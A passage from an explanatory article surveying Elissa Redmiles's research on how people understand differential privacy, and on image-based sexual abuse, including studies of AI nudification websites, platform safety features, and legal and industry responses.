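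| Law enforcement with a court order | 40% | Protected | Exposed |

The central model thus protects against only one of these leaks, which was among those that worried people least. Among people who cared about hackers, the odds of sharing were about three times as high when the researchers said there was no risk of a hack as when they described a high risk.

For the second survey, the researchers collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, news media and academic work, and wrote or chose six typical ones. None made people detectably more willing to share. With only about 170 people per description, the survey could have missed a modest effect.

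The descriptions did change what people believed. Respondents who read that people "incur almost no risk" by joining a dataset had 2.6 times the odds of thinking their data was safe from hackers, compared with those who read no description. They would be right under the local model but not the central model, and the descriptions did not specify which was in use.

An earlier experiment by Xiong and colleagues found that differential privacy did make people more willing to share sensitive information. However, the researchers showed the explanation again to anyone who misunderstood it, and excluded those who still did not understand. Both results may well be correct, because a good explanation can help people who take time to understand it, while a passing mention does little.

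### Explanations that worked

Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues, again including Redmiles, then tested three explanations of epsilon itself on 963 people in *What Are the Chances?* (2023). One gave the odds in words, another added a grid of icons, and the last showed sample reports that the system might produce.

The text explanations compare what happens when a person takes part with what happens when they don't. For example, an employee might be deciding whether to give a manager a bad review, when the manager already knows how everyone else answered. The company publishes the number of bad reviews with noise added in the central model, and the manager picks whichever of the two possible totals is closer to the published number. With an epsilon of 0.5, about 39 of 100 possible reports would suggest a bad review even if the employee stayed out, compared with about 61 if the employee took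 part. With an epsilon of 2, the figures would be 18 and 82, so the report would reveal much more.

People who saw the odds, with or without icons, understood the risk better than people who saw sample reports. They were also more likely to feel they had enough information than people who read an existing explanation that left epsilon out. The sample reports seem to have confused people. None of the three explanations made people feel they understood the protection meaningfully better.

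Respondents were much more willing to share when an explanation included epsilon, and less willing as the protection got weaker. This is more encouraging than the 2021 result because people responded to the strength of the protection, not just to a reassuring name.

Even people who understand epsilon perfectly may still not know who holds the true answers. To address this gap, Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues, including Redmiles, tried out metaphors, diagrams and privacy labels in interviews, then tested improved metaphors and labels on 698 people (*Models Matter*, 2024). The labels work like nutrition labels on food. Each row names a possible leak, such as a hack or a court order, and shows whether the system protects against it.

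The labels were a promising way to give people accurate expectations. Descriptions of how the noise works were not enough alone, but adding a short one to a label increased trust. More trust is only an improvement if the system deserves it, so the accurate expectations matter more. In *We Need a Standard* (2025), a study toward a common label, specialists wanted the label to include epsilon and related technical values. These would help experts compare systems, but most users would still need the consequences explained.

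### Self-interest and AI-generated art

People may also judge a rule by how it treats them personally, which researchers call egocentricity. Wang and colleagues showed this with an algorithm that decided which MTurk workers received a special qualification. According to Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people considered the algorithm less fair when it decided against them. The 2022 bail survey found no evidence of a similar bias, in which respondents' own age, gender or race would shape their views on using those traits, but few respondents were likely to face a bail decision.

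*Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024), by Redmiles and her collaborators, examines the role of egocentricity, competition and experience in people's views. Some people have a personal stake in the issue. Someone who has made an image with AI would gain from a rule that grants its maker the copyright, while an artist whose work helped train the system might lose.

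## Consent and AI-generated intimate images

Redmiles's copyright study concerned who should own a picture made with AI. When the picture is a fake nude of a real person, that person's consent is a more basic issue than ownership. Making such a picture without consent is a form of image-based sexual abuse, as is sharing or threatening to share a real intimate image without consent. Researchers call these fakes AI-generated non-consensual intimate imagery, and they call the services that make them from ordinary photos nudification applications.

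Consenting to make an intimate image does not mean consenting to share it or to let everyone see it. A woman who sends her partner a nude photo has agreed to make it and to let him look at it, but not to let him show his friends. If a stranger runs her holiday photo through a nudification app, the stranger has made and viewed an intimate image of her without her consent, even if they never share it. Most protections cover only one of these acts. An app that blocks screenshots may limit sharing, but it can't protect someone whose intimate image was generated from an ordinary photo.

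*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) surveyed more than 16,000 adults in 10 countries, and 22.6% reported some form of image-based sexual abuse. The AI-generated kind is rarer; in a survey of similar size cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Both figures are self-reported, so they probably miss some victims.

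### A computer-security problem

Security researchers usually start from a threat model, which describes what someone needs to protect, who might attack it and how. Hamilton, Kaptchuk and colleagues (2024), including Redmiles, drew one up for commercial intimacy online, such as sex workers' dealings with clients. Intimate images are hard to protect because the attacker may be the person the sender chose to trust. End-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, keeps out hackers and the platform but doesn't stop the recipient from forwarding the picture. AI also lets attackers who have never met the victim create an intimate image from an ordinary photo.

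No single barrier covers all of these people, so Redmiles favors defense in depth, which uses several independent layers of protection so that a person is still protected if one fails. Suppose each of three layers stops half of all attempts. If the layers fail independently, only one attempt in eight succeeds. But if the same determined half gets past every layer, half of all attempts still succeed. The approach therefore works best when the layers stop different people.

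### What people who share images do

For *Did They F***ing Consent to That?* (2024), Qin, Hamilton, Redmiles and colleagues interviewed 52 adults in 14 European countries between August and November 2022. All had willingly shared intimate images in the previous year, 24 as sex workers and 28 for noncommercial reasons. Twenty-two had experienced image-based sexual abuse, mostly when someone passed on an image without permission.

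The participants mainly feared that a recipient would do that. More than a third also worried about hackers or data breaches, and almost a third about someone finding the images by accident through a shared device or account. Three-fifths had used messages that expire after a set time. About half asked recipients not to store or share the images, and half left out their faces, tattoos or other identifying details. A third relied on notifications that a recipient had taken a screenshot.

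Around half of the participants sent images through the app they were already chatting in, because switching would spoil the moment. A specialist app would not help these people, however good its protections. Participants who sold images often had to use whatever their clients preferred, as in the 2021 study of sex workers' security practices. They still took more precautions than other participants, partly because they could get detailed advice from fellow sex workers. The advice participants most often got from society and the media was not to share images at all.

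The proportions don't represent the general public. The participants were English-speaking volunteers, and 73% had at least a bachelor's degree. The study also excluded people who had stopped sharing images, including those who stopped because of abuse.

### Intimacy settings and the case for friction

Redmiles and her coauthors first turned the interviews into recommendations in *Toward Safer Intimate Futures*, a 2023 European Sex Workers Rights Alliance report. Participants had used more than 40 technologies to store and share images, so the team concluded that any platform that handles photos should expect intimate ones. Frye writes in *New Report Encourages Tech Companies to Prevent Image-Based Abuse* that Redmiles wants companies to offer "a comprehensive set of intimacy settings" built from existing technology. These include screenshot notifications, watermarks and the automatic removal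 of metadata, the hidden information about where an image comes from.

The 2024 paper describes how a sender could make one picture expire, or put a password on it, without changing the rest of the conversation. Participants suggested an "intimate picture mode" that would turn on suitable protections together, so senders wouldn't have to adjust each setting separately. Qin and colleagues checked eight popular platforms and found that none fully offered everything participants wanted.

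The participants wanted screenshots blocked even though they knew a recipient could photograph the screen with another phone. The argument is that a block may still stop someone who would save a picture on impulse but won't fetch a second phone to do it. A sender who is notified of a screenshot also learns whom to stop trusting. One participant who received such a notification asked the recipient to delete the image.

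The argument is sensible, but the interviews can't show how often friction works, because the team asked about sending images, not about being tempted to pass them on. One participant thought that expiring messages might even encourage recipients to save what they would otherwise ignore. Disappearing messages can also destroy evidence. Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues found in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (2025) that victims have to turn to platforms both to collect evidence and to report abuse. One of Qin's participants proposed a partial solution, in which an unsent message would disappear for the recipient but the sender would keep a copy.

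Qin and colleagues go further and call the lack of protective features a form of victim-blaming, because it leaves people to prevent their own abuse. The 2023 report had already called it "unacceptable" to hold people responsible for where their images end up when technology could prevent the abuse. The Berkman Klein Center's *Toward Safer Intimate Features* (2023) reproduces that passage. Companies that have never considered the problem are not blaming anyone on purpose, but the practical point holds because a platform can change a default for millions of people at once.

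Some companies have accepted part of that responsibility. In September 2024, technology companies, civil-society groups and academics announced the IBSA Principles, voluntary commitments to prevent and respond to image-based sexual abuse (NNEDV, *Companies, Civil Society, Academics Announce Voluntary Principles to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, 2024). The signatories include Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, Discord, Bumble and Match Group (Gender Matters, *Addressing Image-Based Sexual Abuse in the Global South*). Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, also signed, so the principles are relevant to making fake images as well as spreading them. Because the principles are voluntary, they bind only companies that care about their reputation.

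### Making, sharing and seeking out

In *Violation of my body* (2024), Natalie Grace Brigham, Miranda Wei, Kohno and Redmiles examined attitudes to deepfakes, which are realistic fake media. They asked 315 people in the United States to imagine that someone had made a deepfake of them without their consent. The study's 18 vignettes included sexual and nonsexual content.

Respondents strongly opposed making such content and opposed sharing it even more, especially when it showed a sexual act. Some were more accepting of people who sought it out, which was the closest act to viewing that the study covered. Seeking it out is arguably worse than viewing it, because someone can see an image by accident.

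Respondents gave some reasons based on harm and others based on rights, which may help explain the leniency toward searching. Someone who considers only harm may see nothing wrong with a private search that the victim never learns about. But if people have a right to decide whether sexual images of them exist, the search is wrong whether or not the victim finds out, because the searcher is looking for something the victim never agreed to. Private searches can also contribute to harm by giving others a reason to make these images.

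The study's participants answered questions about images of themselves. Researchers have found egocentricity in how people judge algorithms, so people might be more forgiving when the victim is a celebrity or a stranger.

### The business of nudification

In *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), including Redmiles and Kohno, studied nudification websites. They collected the names of 24 sites from nonprofits and from articles that ranked them. Four had gone offline by the final round of research in July 2024. The researchers went through the remaining 20 as a customer would, recording what each page offered, what it cost and when they were prompted to log in. Two people independently examined the first ten sites and largely agreed.

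The researchers uploaded no photos because they thought it unethical to give anyone's picture to these sites. They therefore recorded what the sites advertised without testing whether the features worked. They also withheld the sites' names to avoid sending them visitors.

| What the researchers found | Sites out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Specializes in nude images of women | 19 |
| Asks users to confirm that they are adults | 14 |
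| Mentions the consent of the person in the photo | 10 |
| Offers to place that person in sexual scenes | 9 |
| States that the person must be an adult | 7 |
| Verifies that person's consent | 0 |
| Accepts cryptocurrency | 17 |
| Allows sign-in with a Google account | 12 |
| Accepts PayPal | 8 |
| Pays affiliates a share of revenue | 8 |
| Accepts credit cards | 7 |
| Sells other businesses access to its AI model | 5 |

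The software predicts a plausible body and draws it in place of the clothing, so the nude body in the picture is invented. But the face belongs to a real person, who suffers the consequences if an employer or a classmate believes the picture.

Verifying consent is possible in principle. Gibson and colleagues point to adult platforms, which check performers' identity documents, review uploads by hand and compare faces with verified identities. The drawback is that the company would hold sensitive documents. None of the 20 sites tried such checks, and at most they asked users to promise that they had permission.

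All 20 sites were businesses. Excluding one that used human editors, the average price at the cheapest paid level was $0.31 an image, with a range of $0.06 to $1.00. *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025), an essay about the study that Redmiles coauthored, gives an average of $0.64 and compares it with $87.50, the average price of a commissioned video on a deepfake forum. A video takes more work than a still image, so the comparison exaggerates the fall in price. The fall in required skill is clearer, because a customer no longer has to find a forum, hire anyone or understand the technology.

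At the six sites that disclosed a rate, affiliates, who bring in customers, received 25% to 50% of the resulting revenue. According to the essay, customers often use abusive images to show off to one another, and images with a site's watermark or link also advertise the site, which leads to more abuse.

The paper was a runner-up for the Internet Defense Prize, which Meta funds. Redmiles said the team was honored that Meta recognized its "defense-in-depth approach", according to Georgetown University's *Georgetown Faculty Co-Author Runner-Up for 2025 Internet Defense Prize at USENIX Security*. Redmiles and Gibson note in their essay that nudification services advertised on Instagram, which Meta owns. In November 2025 the paper also won best social-impact paper at the CSAW Applied Research Competition, according to Georgetown University's *Georgetown Faculty Co-Authored Paper Wins Best Paper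 in Social Impact*.

### Pressure on other companies

The sites depend on companies that have no interest in sexual abuse and might be willing to cut them off. Gibson and colleagues cite a precedent from spam research, in which investigators traced a network's profits to three banks and halted the network.

Payments are harder to block here. If PayPal and the credit card companies refused all 20 sites, 17 could still take cryptocurrency, and five already took nothing else. However, these sites use payment gateways, companies that make cryptocurrency easy for ordinary customers to use, and the gateways could refuse them too. Google could withdraw its sign-in service from 12 sites, but that would mostly inconvenience customers, who can generally register by email. Losing a web host would take a site offline until it found another. Shutting down one of the five sites that sell access to their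 models might disable several others that run on the same model under different names.

A company that enforces such a ban has to distinguish abuse from lawful sexual expression. A payment company that avoided anything sexual could cut off the sex workers whose safety Redmiles has long studied. Gibson and colleagues suggest looking for signs of abuse, such as the phrases that nudification sites use to promote themselves.

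*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) extends this approach to 11 kinds of technology, including training datasets, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores. These categories should remain fairly stable as individual services appear and disappear, so a rule for app stores could outlast any particular app.

Abusers may move elsewhere when a site closes, and there is good evidence that plenty of alternatives exist. A major deepfake forum closed in 2025, yet making these images was as easy as ever, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. One service's main site alone had nearly two million visits that October. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 offers of AI-enabled sexual content on an ordinary freelance marketplace. About 75% of the sellers had joined in 2025, and 87.6% of the offers broke the marketplace's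 rules. Those rules did not keep the sellers out, whether they had moved from the forum or were new to the business.

Someone who loses access to a 31-cent website and has to hire a freelancer instead must pay more and reveal the plan to another person. The friction argument is strongest for customers who can only use what a simple website offers. But the alternatives are getting easier to use. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) counts nearly 200 programs, built on openly available face-swapping models, that let people without technical skills make fake images within minutes. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on the forum 4chan, describes the barrier to making this content as remarkably low.

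Pressure on companies would therefore probably deter casual customers more than committed ones. How much abuse it would prevent depends on how many people give up when a service disappears, and counts of websites, sellers and visits don't measure that.

### Removal after the fact

The Take It Down Act, a US federal law of May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, or to threaten to do so. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and had until May 2026 to set up a process for this. The law mainly protects consent to sharing, and it does not make it a crime to create a fake nude and keep it private.

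It can still help many victims. ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found that public humiliation was a common motive for making these images, along with control over the victim, and the images can't publicly humiliate someone if nobody else sees them. But images can spread widely within 48 hours. In January 2024, one post with fake sexual images of Taylor Swift drew more than 45 million views within 17 hours, as Gibson, Redmiles and their coauthors recount in the essay. Redmiles made a similar point in 2023, telling Frye that talk about justice after the fact does nothing to reduce how often the abuse occurs.

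Platforms can compute a digital fingerprint of a known image and block copies of it, but Qin and colleagues warn that attackers have recovered partial information about original images from some fingerprints, and that false matches could needlessly alarm people. Fingerprinting also requires a copy of the image, and the victim may never have seen the fake. Its maker can also generate a different one for a few cents.

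Watermarks could help investigators trace a fake to the site that produced it, but seven of the 20 sites sold watermark removal to their highest-paying customers. Gibson and colleagues note that a law could require watermarks, though the watermarks would also have to survive users' attempts to remove them.

### Redmiles on AI

Redmiles holds computer scientists partly responsible for the harm their inventions make possible. Nudification tools, for example, use inpainting, a technique that fills in part of a picture and can also repair old photographs. In the Internet Defense Prize announcement, she said researchers needed "to focus just as much on innovating as on protecting people from harm". The nudification paper suggests that developers of open-source AI consider tracking abusive uses of their models and controlling access to risky features, as is done with sensitive genetic data, which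 medical researchers must apply to use. Such controls can't recall models that people have already downloaded, so they are more useful for future models.

In the essay, she and her coauthors call nudification the logical outcome of turning generative AI into a product that exploits intimacy and the desire for profit, rather than a fringe misuse of the technology. They also write that researchers "must not study abuse by recreating it." They see a problem even with using a volunteer's photo, because a student may not feel free to refuse a supervisor and nobody can foresee what will happen to the image later. They were instead exploring tests with images of AI-generated people, with the faces covered in case the AI had reproduced a real person.

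The National Science Foundation is funding further work with a $1.2 million grant, of which Georgetown receives $542,000. Georgetown University's *Georgetown Secures NSF Grant Focused on Socio-Technical Interventions Against AI-Generated Abuse* lists Redmiles, Kohno and Sarah Adel Bargal at Georgetown, Asia Eaton at Florida International University and Amy Adele Hasinoff at the University of Colorado Denver. Eaton and Hasinoff are social scientists, and the project combines their methods with technical interventions.

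The research collective Safe Digital Intimacy puts the research into practice by offering platforms design principles, product recommendations and profiles of typical users. It works on safer sharing, the risks of synthetic content and ethical datasets for research.
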